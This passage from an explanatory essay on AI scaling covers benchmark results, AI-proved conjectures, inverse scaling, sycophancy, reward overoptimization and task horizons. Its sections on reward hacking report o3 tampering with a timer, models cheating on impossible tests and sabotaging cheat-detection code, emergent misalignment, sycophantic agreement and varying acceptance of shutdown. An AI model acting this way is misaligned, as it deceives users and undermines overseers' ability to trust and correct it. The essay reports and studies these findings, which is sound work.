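| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |

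In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The alternative keeps the model's hidden reasoning and summarises older material when the record gets too long. The title of OpenAI's write-up of its own experiment, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), implies a starting score of about 13%, so the two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol probably come from different games or conditions.

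The scores and costs in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* help to separate longer reasoning from better memory:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Cost | Score with reasoning kept | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

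More reasoning helped a lot in the standard set-up, and it even saved money because Astra wasted fewer actions. When Astra's earlier reasoning was available, more reasoning made almost no difference. In the standard runs, Astra probably used much of the extra reasoning to rediscover things it had already worked out and lost.

Keeping the reasoning is a modest change in memory that requires no new parameters. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts it as fair because any customer can use these settings and nobody designed them for the test. Software written for particular games is different because it may not help with others. Claude Opus 4.6, with a hand-built program around it, scored 97.1% on a game the program's designers knew and 0% on one they didn't.

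Memory can't explain all of Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, since Sol had the same help and did far worse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together, so outsiders can't tell how much a larger or better-trained base model contributed.

Astra also behaved differently from the earlier models. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that those two models often understood the local effect of an action but misunderstood the game as a whole. Astra wrote down each game's rules as compact logical statements and invented a shorthand to track what was happening. Marcus could reasonably call this symbol manipulation, but nobody had built it into the model by hand.

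#### Practice on the format

Even if all the held-back games are new to a model, the type of game may not be. Opus 5 came out after ARC-AGI-3's format became public, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that Anthropic may have trained it on similar puzzles. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the rules of one conventional Witness game before making a move, but did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Dai and Fan suspect something similar happened with ARC-AGI-2, because models from before its release all did badly, even those that could count a long way.

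Practice of this kind wouldn't make the results worthless, since people also get better at unfamiliar games by playing other games, but it does mean that the scores overstate how efficiently the models learn. Buntz's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (2026) reports that Astra needed 51.7% fewer moves per level than the human baseline. But the 55 games cost $18,817, or about $340 each, while ARC Prize estimates that the electricity used by a human player's brain costs less than a tenth of a cent. Mastering the games also didn't bring improvement everywhere. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did no better than GPT-6 Astra on an index of coding tasks.

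### Proofs that nobody had written

People can solve every ARC-AGI-3 game, usually in minutes. An open mathematical problem is a better test of whether a model can solve new problems, because there is no solution to copy. But a model that passes this test may still do poorly on the games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on them after proving the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks.

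On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Port, in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, equivalent to one agent working non-stop for a century. The computing and electricity cost an estimated $10 million or more. A few mathematicians coordinated the work but didn't contribute their expertise to the argument.

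The method's originality is disputed. Live Science reported in September that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster believes OpenAI adopted the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents completed an extremely difficult proof from someone else's idea, which would be weaker evidence that they can come up with such an idea themselves.

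OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is better evidence of invention. The conjecture is about puzzles in which each rule links two variables, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. The conjecture is that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can reliably tell puzzles in which almost all the rules can hold at once from those in which almost none can. For the problem of splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them, the standard method guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard.

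Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. If a leading specialist doesn't recognise the central idea, the model is unlikely to have found it ready-made in its training text. The construction may still combine familiar mathematics, as most human proofs do. But if that counts as interpolation, saying that models only interpolate doesn't identify a limit on what they can discover.

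Alpöge and Claude settled the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, in November. Port reports that Alpöge supplied the initial strategy and that Claude later proposed several surprising steps that proved crucial, so it is hard to credit the originality to either of them. Humans contributed less to the three-dimensional case of Hadwiger's covering conjecture, which states that any convex solid can be covered by at most eight smaller copies of itself. A cube needs all eight, because no smaller copy can cover two of its corners. Nakanune.ru's *ИИ решил еще две важные математические задачи* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon proved this case with minimal help.

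### What checking and search contributed

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the previous ones, so agents can try thousands of unlikely ideas and discard the failures without a person reading them. The checker also lets people trust a proof that nobody could read. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that the first Lean version of the Riemann proof was 17.4 million lines long, and that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem.

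Checking and parallel search can succeed even if the model rarely produces the right idea, but it must produce it sometimes. Suppose a proof takes 50 steps, with 100 plausible options at each. A blind search would face 10¹⁰⁰ combinations, too many for any number of agents. If a model can narrow each choice to two good options, about 10¹⁵ combinations remain, and checking intermediate results cuts that number further. OpenAI's breakthroughs came only once the base model's loss reached about 0.76, so better prediction may have made the search feasible.

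Mathematics is unusually well suited to this approach, and people had chosen all these problems and stated them precisely. The Russian scientist Alexei Khokhlov, quoted by Nakanune.ru, says it is still unknown whether AI can formulate its own scientific problems. AI has done less well at open-ended research. In a test Buntz describes, agents had six days and $3,000 to carry out research projects. They could run experiments and write papers, but they kept pursuing weak hypotheses, and reviewers rejected the results. The ARC Prize Foundation plans to target this "invention gap" with ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027.

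Even in mathematics, search doesn't always lead to a new idea. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and a simple geometric rule combines any two of its rational solutions into another. The curve's rank is the number of independent solutions needed to generate infinitely many others with this rule. In November 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* reported that AI-assisted searches had raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32 since August. The previous increase, from 28 to 29, had taken 18 years. But the searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. They also left open the deeper question of whether ranks have an upper limit, because each new curve shows only that any limit must be at least as high as its rank.

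## What scaling does when the training target is wrong

A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so a model that gets better at satisfying it also gets better at mathematics. Few training targets are this exact. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write, and later training rewards it for answers that raters prefer or that pass a set of tests. Each of these targets differs in places from what people want. Scaling makes a model better at meeting the target, so where the two differ, the model's behaviour can stay wrong or get worse as its loss falls.

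### Predicting mistakes

Suppose 80% of the web pages that answer a certain question repeat a popular myth and 20% give the true answer. A small model that has learned only the format gives each answer a probability of 50%, for an average loss of 0.69. A larger model that has learned the real proportions has a loss of 0.50, the lowest possible. If each model then outputs the answer it rates as more probable, the larger model always repeats the myth, while the small one gives the true answer about half the time.

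*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that among early models, larger ones gave fewer correct answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of a common misconception. It also describes tests of Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code. Larger versions wrote more correct programs overall, but a subtle bug in the prompt hurt their performance more. Bugs in real code tend to appear near other bugs, so a model that adds another is often predicting well.

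In such cases, the larger model may well have learned the truth. It might predict the correct answer in a passage that reads like a textbook and the myth in one that reads like a forum post. If so, the error arises because the model was trained to predict text rather than to answer truthfully, and later training can often fix it.

Pretraining can also cover the right skills but weight them wrongly. On the skills account, a model learns common forum phrases long before research mathematics. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, making the millionth most common skill the ten-thousandth most common lets a model a hundredth of the size learn it. Changing the data mix therefore often takes much less compute than enlarging the model.

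### The Inverse Scaling Prize

McKenzie and colleagues ran a public contest to find tasks on which larger models did worse. They received 99 entries, tested them on models trained with 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations, and awarded 11 third prizes. No entry won a higher prize, largely because none showed convincingly that the failure would matter in the real world.

One winning task, Hindsight Neglect, asks whether someone was right to accept a bet. The prompt gives ten solved examples and then a new case. The expected values here are added for the reader and were not in the prompt:

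| Bet | Expected value | What happened | Right decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% chance of losing $900, 9% chance of winning $5 | −$818.55 | Lost $900 | No |
| 30% chance of losing $5, 70% chance of winning $250 | +$173.50 | Won $250 | Yes |
| Eight more examples of the same kind | | | |
| 94% chance of losing $50, 6% chance of winning $5 | −$46.70 | Won $5 | ? |

Models were asked whether a player was right to take a bad bet that happened to win. The correct answer is no, because the player got lucky. But in all ten examples the models were shown, the good bets won and the bad ones lost, so the rule "say yes if the player won" fit the examples as well as the rule "say yes if the bet was good". The smallest models used neither rule and scored about 50%. From roughly 10²² training operations, many models followed the easier rule and scored below chance. GPT-4 got every case right.

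Larger models did worse on other winning tasks for different reasons. In Memo Trap, the model has to end a famous saying with an unusual word, but larger models were more likely to complete the saying from memory. In Modus Tollens, larger models made a logical error that people also make, perhaps because the models had learned it from people.

Many of these trends later reversed. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM, whose largest version had used about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. As model size increased, performance fell steadily on four of the 11 tasks, fell and then recovered on six, and rose throughout on one. Adding a single solved example to the prompt ended the steady decline on those four tasks. Wei, Kim and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models learn an easier task that resembles the real one,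 while the largest models can tell the two apart.

A recovery didn't always mean good performance. On several tasks the largest PaLM model still did no better than the smallest, and GPT-4 did worse on Memo Trap than every GPT-3 model. On another task, models trained with up to about 10²¹ operations got better with scale at copying a sentence that contained a command, but larger ones increasingly obeyed the command, although the prompt had told them not to. They had become better at following instructions, including ones they should have ignored.

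Inverse scaling still appears in newer work. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found 115 problems out of 1,485 on which models with up to 10 billion parameters beat models with at least 70 billion, by 66.1% to 41.5% on average. But the researchers chose these problems because the small models had done better on them, which exaggerates the gap.

### Sycophancy and model size

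Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. Researchers usually blame reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer, because people often prefer to hear that they are right.

Early studies found that larger models were at least as sycophantic as smaller ones. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) asked PaLM models for opinions after the user had stated a view. Agreement with the user rose by 19.8% from the 8-billion-parameter model to the 62-billion-parameter model, and by another 10.0% from there to the 540-billion-parameter model. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) challenged models' answers to factual questions and found that sycophancy did not fall with size in Llama 2 and rose with size in Qwen.

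Newer models show a better trend with size on factual questions. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, gave 14 open models about 42,000 questions, both alone and with a right or wrong suggestion from the user. Averaged over topics, a wrong suggestion made the models abandon a correct answer 20% of the time, and a right one made them correct a wrong answer 53% of the time. Larger models followed wrong suggestions less often, although most of the improvement came below 10 billion parameters. In most families they also accepted right suggestions more often. They weren't consistently better at correcting their own errors when the user's suggestion was also wrong.

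These results don't show that the older trend reversed, since an opinion question has no correct answer for a model to keep. Seo and colleagues also required models to answer in a word or phrase, without reasoning. This matters because *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when models can't finish reasoning, giving in to the user and correcting themselves look like a single tendency to change the answer. When models have enough room to reason, the two can be told apart, and the user's objections lead to more corrections than new errors.

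Human ratings are only part of the cause of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) compared 13 model versions from different stages of training. Every base model already deferred to claims in its prompt, as one might expect of a text predictor, since later text in a document usually agrees with earlier text. The tendency to drop an answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every model with later training.

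Later training on preferences can make a model more sycophantic as the dataset grows. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), sycophancy rose with the number of preference examples, about as fast as the model learned the preferences themselves. The researchers could remove over 70% of the dataset without reducing sycophancy, so the cause was probably not a few bad examples that a developer could filter out.

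Current leading models still have the problem. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte et al., 2026) tested eight models in ten-turn conversations with a simulated user who pressured them. Failure rates ranged from 26% of scenarios (Grok 4.6) to 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash). Ordinary conversations would probably produce fewer failures, because the researchers preferred scenarios that one of the eight models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had already failed.

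A prompt telling the models to put accuracy first reduced GPT-6 Astra's failures from 27% to 3% and Gemini's from 64% to 7%, so the models could resist the pressure but often didn't by default. The same prompt made their responses colder. On a separate set of scenarios, Gemini's responses ignored or misrepresented the user's feelings in 42% of cases, up from 5.5%. A prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth prevented most of this loss of warmth, though the researchers had tuned it to their own scoring rules.

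### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

Reasoning models can also be scaled by using more computation on each answer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which longer reasoning lowered accuracy. In one task, the model reads that you have an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant statistics or computer code, and must say how many fruits you have. Claude Opus 4 got almost every such question right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when it reasoned at length about the versions with irrelevant statistics.

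Some failures seem to come from what training rewarded. When a trivial question resembled a famous puzzle, such as the birthday paradox, models often applied the puzzle's complicated solution. OpenAI's o3 did better when extra distractions made the puzzle harder to recognise. A model trained mostly on difficult problems is rarely rewarded for recognising that a problem is easy.

In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Study time was the best predictor, but as Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress. Giving it a few real examples largely fixed this.

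The evidence is weaker where the models chose how long to reason, because a model may write more when it is already confused. Gema and colleagues took five answers to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. On the most distracting fruit questions, the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1 fell from 70% to 30% as its reasoning got longer. Prior confusion can't explain all of Claude's decline, which also appeared when the researchers set the reasoning budget.

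Claude Sonnet 4 also said it would accept being switched off in 47% of its answers with long reasoning, down from 60% without it, while o3's rate rose from 72% to 76%. Most of the other safety questions showed no clear trend. Performance on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks hardly worsened with longer reasoning, so larger models and longer reasoning seem to expose different faults. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) covers questions that depend on stored facts, where more reasoning can't easily supply a fact that the model never learned.

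### Optimising an imperfect reward

People can't rate every answer during training, so developers train a reward model to predict people's ratings and use its score as the reward. The language model then learns to raise that score, including in ways that people wouldn't like. For example, if people usually rated longer answers higher, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers even when the extra length no longer helps.

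Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of optimising language models against an imperfect reward model. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its score as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then optimised language models to score highly on the smaller ones.

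The distance *d* measures how far optimisation had moved a model from its starting point. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) between the new model and the starting model. KL is the logarithm of how many times more probable the new model makes an answer than the starting model did, averaged over the new model's answers.

In best-of-*n* sampling, the simplest form of optimisation, the model writes *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest imitation score. Its KL is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, and the true reward followed

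R = d(a − bd)

Here *a* sets how quickly the true reward rises at first, and *b* sets how strongly further optimisation works against it. With invented values of *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.1, the formula gives:

| Distance (*d*) | Answers to choose from (*n*) | True reward (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 147 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 24 million | 1.6 |
| 6 | about 10¹⁶ | 1.2 |
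| 8 | about 10²⁸ | 0 |

As distance increases, the true reward climbs quickly, levels off at a peak at *d* = 4 and falls back to its starting level at *d* = 8, while the imitation score keeps rising. Nobody would sample millions of answers to one question, but reinforcement learning can move a model much further from its starting point. The curve for reinforcement learning rises and falls in a similar way, with log *d* replacing the second *d* in the formula.

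As reward models grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, the true reward reached a higher peak and the harmful term shrank. In the invented example, halving *b* would double both the distance to the peak and its height. More rating data also helped, once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons.

Enlarging the language model had less effect. A model with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but the true reward of both peaked at almost the same distance from their starting points. The gap between the reward model's score and the true reward was also nearly the same, so the larger model didn't exploit the reward model's mistakes more. The experiment compared only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues warn that their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately.

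*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods that learn from people's preferences without a separate reward model. Smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as length, which is again a point in favour of larger models.

### Reward hacking and its side effects

When a program checks the model's answers, the corresponding failure is reward hacking, in which the model gets the reward without doing the task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) reported that o3 did this in about 30% of its runs on one set of AI research tasks, but in under 1% on a broader set of software tasks. In one run, o3 was asked to speed up a program. It found the answer the scoring program had already computed, returned it and interfered with the timer. When METR asked o3 whether such behaviour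 matched the user's intentions, it said no, so knowing more about what people want wouldn't have solved the problem.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models coding tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time in one version, and stronger models generally cheated more. The models also differed in their training, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of size. Gao and colleagues mention that Pan and colleagues, working in simpler environments, sometimes saw behaviour change abruptly as agents became more capable. If that also happens in language models, tests on small ones could miss the change.

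A narrow fault in training can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. On selected questions that had nothing to do with code, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. This didn't happen when the model was trained on the same code but the users in the examples had asked for it for a security class. The model trained on the original examples had therefore evidently learned something about the kind of assistant that would write such code.

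It is unclear whether this effect grows with model size. GPT-4o mini showed almost none of it in the original study, which suggested that larger models might be more vulnerable. But Turner, Soligo and colleagues later produced it in a model with half a billion parameters. The choice of training examples seems to matter at least as much as size.

For Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, and in 12% of trials it also sabotaged code meant to detect cheating. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting prevented most of the wider misbehavior, although the model still cheated.

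### Gaps that narrow and gaps that widen

Even an ordinary training target can serve some people better than others. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 models on three text collections, with 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations each, and compared how quickly their errors fell on different kinds of text. If both errors follow power laws in compute C, their ratio does too:

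ratio = g × C^s

The constant *g* sets the initial gap, and *s* is the difference between the two rates of improvement. A group that starts with a higher error catches up if *s* is negative and falls further behind if *s* is positive.

On the MMLU exam questions, the gaps between subjects narrowed as compute increased. With one collection, the loss on humanities questions was 21% worse than on science and mathematics with the least compute but only 4% worse with the most. The models also improved on every variety of English, but the gaps between varieties did not all narrow. Compared with American English, Canadian English caught up, Singaporean English stayed about level, and Nigerian and Sri Lankan English fell further behind, by 0.3% to 0.9% for every tenfold increase in compute. Varieties with more English-speaking internet users improved faster, because a loss averaged over web text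 favours them without anyone choosing this.

Held and colleagues also measured how much probability the models gave to answers that safety researchers consider risky. With more compute, the models became slightly more inclined to endorse self-improvement, gaining influence and copying themselves, but generally not more inclined to endorse scheming or resisting correction. The averages all stayed between about 49% and 53%, and none of the models had further training, so this is weak evidence about how released models behave.

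### The case that larger models are easier to correct

Defenders of scaling can point out that most of these failures shrank when someone specified the task better, and that larger models often made better use of the correction. A single solved example changed PaLM's worst trends, and the largest version benefited on all four tasks. Larger models also accepted correct suggestions more readily in most of the families Seo and colleagues tested. A model that understands instructions well needs less help working out what people meant.

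Correcting the target can also improve a model more than a large increase in size. When OpenAI introduced InstructGPT in 2022, human raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version, trained on human feedback, to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This change of objective counts as structural under the definition used here, but it took little compute and relied on what the model had already learned in pretraining.

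However, people have to notice the error before they can correct it. InstructGPT's raters could judge ordinary answers, but few people can fully judge a long research argument or a large program. Scale may also make some mistakes harder to spot. Seo and colleagues found that larger models tended to become more confident after the user suggested the right answer, even when they then switched from that answer to a wrong one.

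## Whether larger models are more coherent

A model that has learned a popular myth from the web will repeat it every time. This failure is predictable, and a developer who notices it can correct the training target. Other failures change from one attempt to the next. A model asked ten times to fix the same bug might succeed four times and break something different on each of the other six. A better training target wouldn't obviously help here, because nothing suggests that the original target was wrong.

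Statisticians divide error into bias, the consistent part, and variance, the inconsistent part. Scaling could reduce bias faster than variance, so a larger model might know more and still be unable to carry out a long task the same way twice.

### Splitting an error in two

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same questions at least 30 times each and split the average error into two parts:

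error = bias² + variance

Bias² measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one. Variance measures how widely its individual answers scatter around that average. Their measure of incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, with both quantities summed over all the questions:

incoherence = variance / error

Suppose a multiple-choice question has four options and A is correct. Each answer counts as 1 for the option the model chose and 0 for the other three, and the error is the squared distance from the correct answer. Some invented sets of ten answers then give:

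| Ten answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0% |
| A four times, B six times | 0.72 | 0.48 | 1.20 | 40% |
| A four times, B, C and D twice each | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.20 | 60% |
| A nine times, B once | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 90% |

The two models that get 40% of their answers right have the same error, but one of them makes the same mistake each time, so it counts as more coherent. Hägele and colleagues mainly used a logarithmic version of this calculation and found the same general pattern with the squared version.

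### Longer reasoning and larger models

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included MMLU exam questions, harder science questions from GPQA, 500 real software problems from SWE-bench, and questions about AI safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its goals.

In every setting, the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. Difficulty could explain this because hard questions take longer, so the researchers compared each model's longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were much more incoherent but about equally accurate.

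That doesn't prove long reasoning causes the scatter. When the researchers gave the models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved, and incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. Unusually long attempts may be those in which the model had already gone wrong.

The effect of size on coherence depended on how hard the questions were. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on the easiest MMLU questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Larger models still performed better on these questions, but bias fell faster than variance as size increased, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error.

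Hägele and colleagues saw the pattern more clearly in an artificial task. They trained small transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger models finished closer to that point, but again their bias shrank much faster than their variance. They conclude that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it over many steps.

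Incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when variance falls. For example, if a small model has a bias² of 0.60 and a variance of 0.20, and a larger one has 0.10 for each, incoherence doubles from 25% to 50% although variance halves. Someone deciding whether to rely on the larger model would care more about the drop in variance.

### Problems with the measure

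The measure can also rise because a model is improving. In the squared version, a model that guesses at random among four options has an incoherence of 50%. A model that gives the right answer nine times out of ten, and the same wrong answer the rest of the time, has an incoherence of 90%, though few people would call it less coherent.

This may explain part of the difference between easy and hard questions. On hard questions, a larger model may go from always wrong to sometimes right, which adds variance. On easy questions, it may answer nearly everything correctly every time, so the few remaining errors are mostly consistent. Some of those errors may come from questions with a wrong answer key.

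Variance in a model's answers also doesn't show that the model lacks a purpose. For open-ended safety questions, Hägele and colleagues converted each answer into a vector and measured how far apart the vectors were. By this measure, thirty refusals would show some variance if they were worded differently. Nor does bias show that a model is pursuing a goal. A model that always fails to carry a digit makes consistent errors without trying to get the sum wrong.

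The evidence on size is limited as well. The main results come from the Qwen3 models, the small transformers and a survey of 15 people, although the researchers also analysed other models and reached the same conclusion on GPQA. In the survey, five people ranked 60 entities (AI models, organisms, famous people and institutions) by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent, but these rankings reflect only a few people's opinions.

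Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced AI will fail more often through something like industrial accidents than through steady pursuit of a wrong goal. However, their tasks had clear correct answers, and they believed the training targets were sound. They acknowledge that if a target were badly specified, the error it caused would dominate as other errors shrank. Their prediction therefore doesn't apply to sycophancy or reward hacking, where the target is the problem.

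### More consistent preferences

*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, seems to support the opposite conclusion. They tested whether a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, could account for models' choices across many scenarios. No such function exists if a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Two of the eight possible patterns of pairwise choices among three outcomes are circular like this, so a model choosing at random would contradict itself a quarter of the time. The researchers also checked whether models valued a gamble at the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. They found that more capable models had more coherent preferences, and concluded that the models were developing value systems of their own.

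There are several reasons to be cautious about that conclusion:

- The preferences are stated. A model that says it prefers one outcome may not work towards it when it has tools and a long task.
- Being forced to choose can create the appearance of a preference. A model with no preference still has to name an option, and its choice may depend on wording or on which option comes first.
- Human writing already ranks many outcomes fairly consistently. A better text predictor could reproduce that ranking without having values of its own.
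- More capable models also differ in their later training, so a trend with capability doesn't isolate the effect of size.

If a model reliably acts on values it picked up from its training text, the consequences are the same as if the values were its own. For safety, the objection about human writing therefore matters less than the gap in the evidence about whether models do act on these values.

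The two studies can both be right because Mazeika and colleagues compared answers to different questions, while Hägele and colleagues compared repeated attempts at the same one. Suppose a model chooses A over B in 70% of attempts, B over C in 70%, and A over C in 85%. Its overall preferences are in a consistent order, but any single choice is unreliable. Stating a preference is also a short task, and Hägele and colleagues found that larger models became more coherent on easy questions. A model could have settled preferences and still fail to act on them over hundreds of steps.

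### How small errors compound

If each step of a task succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of completing *n* steps without an error is pⁿ. Setting this equal to one half gives the length that a model completes half the time:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

Replacing 0.5 with 0.8 gives the length that it completes 80% of the time.

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
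|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

An increase in accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks tiny on a test of single steps, but it lets a model complete tasks ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that short benchmarks can therefore make progress seem slower than it is.

They also tested whether the steps are independent. To separate carrying out a plan from devising one, they gave models the plan and all the knowledge it required. The models were more likely to make a mistake when their earlier ones were still in the context. Suppose a model gets 99% of steps right until its first error and 95% afterwards. Over 1,000 steps it will make about 46 errors on average, compared with 10 if its accuracy stayed at 99%.

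This resembles Codex's tendency to write worse code when the prompt contained a bug. Making the models larger did not by itself remove the effect. Letting them reason before answering, a change in how they work, reduced it and also allowed them to complete much longer tasks in one go. Sinha and colleagues still found large benefits from model size. Size seems to make the first mistake less likely, while reasoning helps a model avoid repeating it.

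### METR's time horizon

METR measures how long a task can be before a model becomes unreliable, where length is the time a human expert needs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled people first attempt the tasks, which mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to its success rate as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve falls to 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it falls to 80%. Neither is the time the model spends working, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

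*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists 50% horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours because it solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!) reports that Claude Mythos Preview later reached roughly 16 hours. METR considers measurements above that length, using the same tasks, unreliable.

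The 80% horizons are much shorter. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. If models made errors at a constant rate, the 50% horizon would be about 3.1 times the 80% horizon. For Opus 4.5 it was nearly 11 times as long, so compounding errors can't be the whole explanation. In Dai and Fan's counting tests, models were exact up to a limit and then started guessing, which doesn't fit a constant rate either.

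Tasks of the same length evidently differ a lot in how hard they are for a model. METR reports that on tasks taking people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If we split the error into bias and variance in the same way, scoring success as 1 and failure as 0, variance would account for at most about 17% of it. The true share could be higher, since a model with a 10% chance of success fails all six attempts about half the time. Still, many of GPT-5's failures appear to have been consistent. The most likely reason is that it lacked a particular skill, which is a much more ordinary problem than pursuing a wrong goal.

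METR's update of November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*) added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially but that models did worse on tasks requiring judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

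### Tidy tasks and real work

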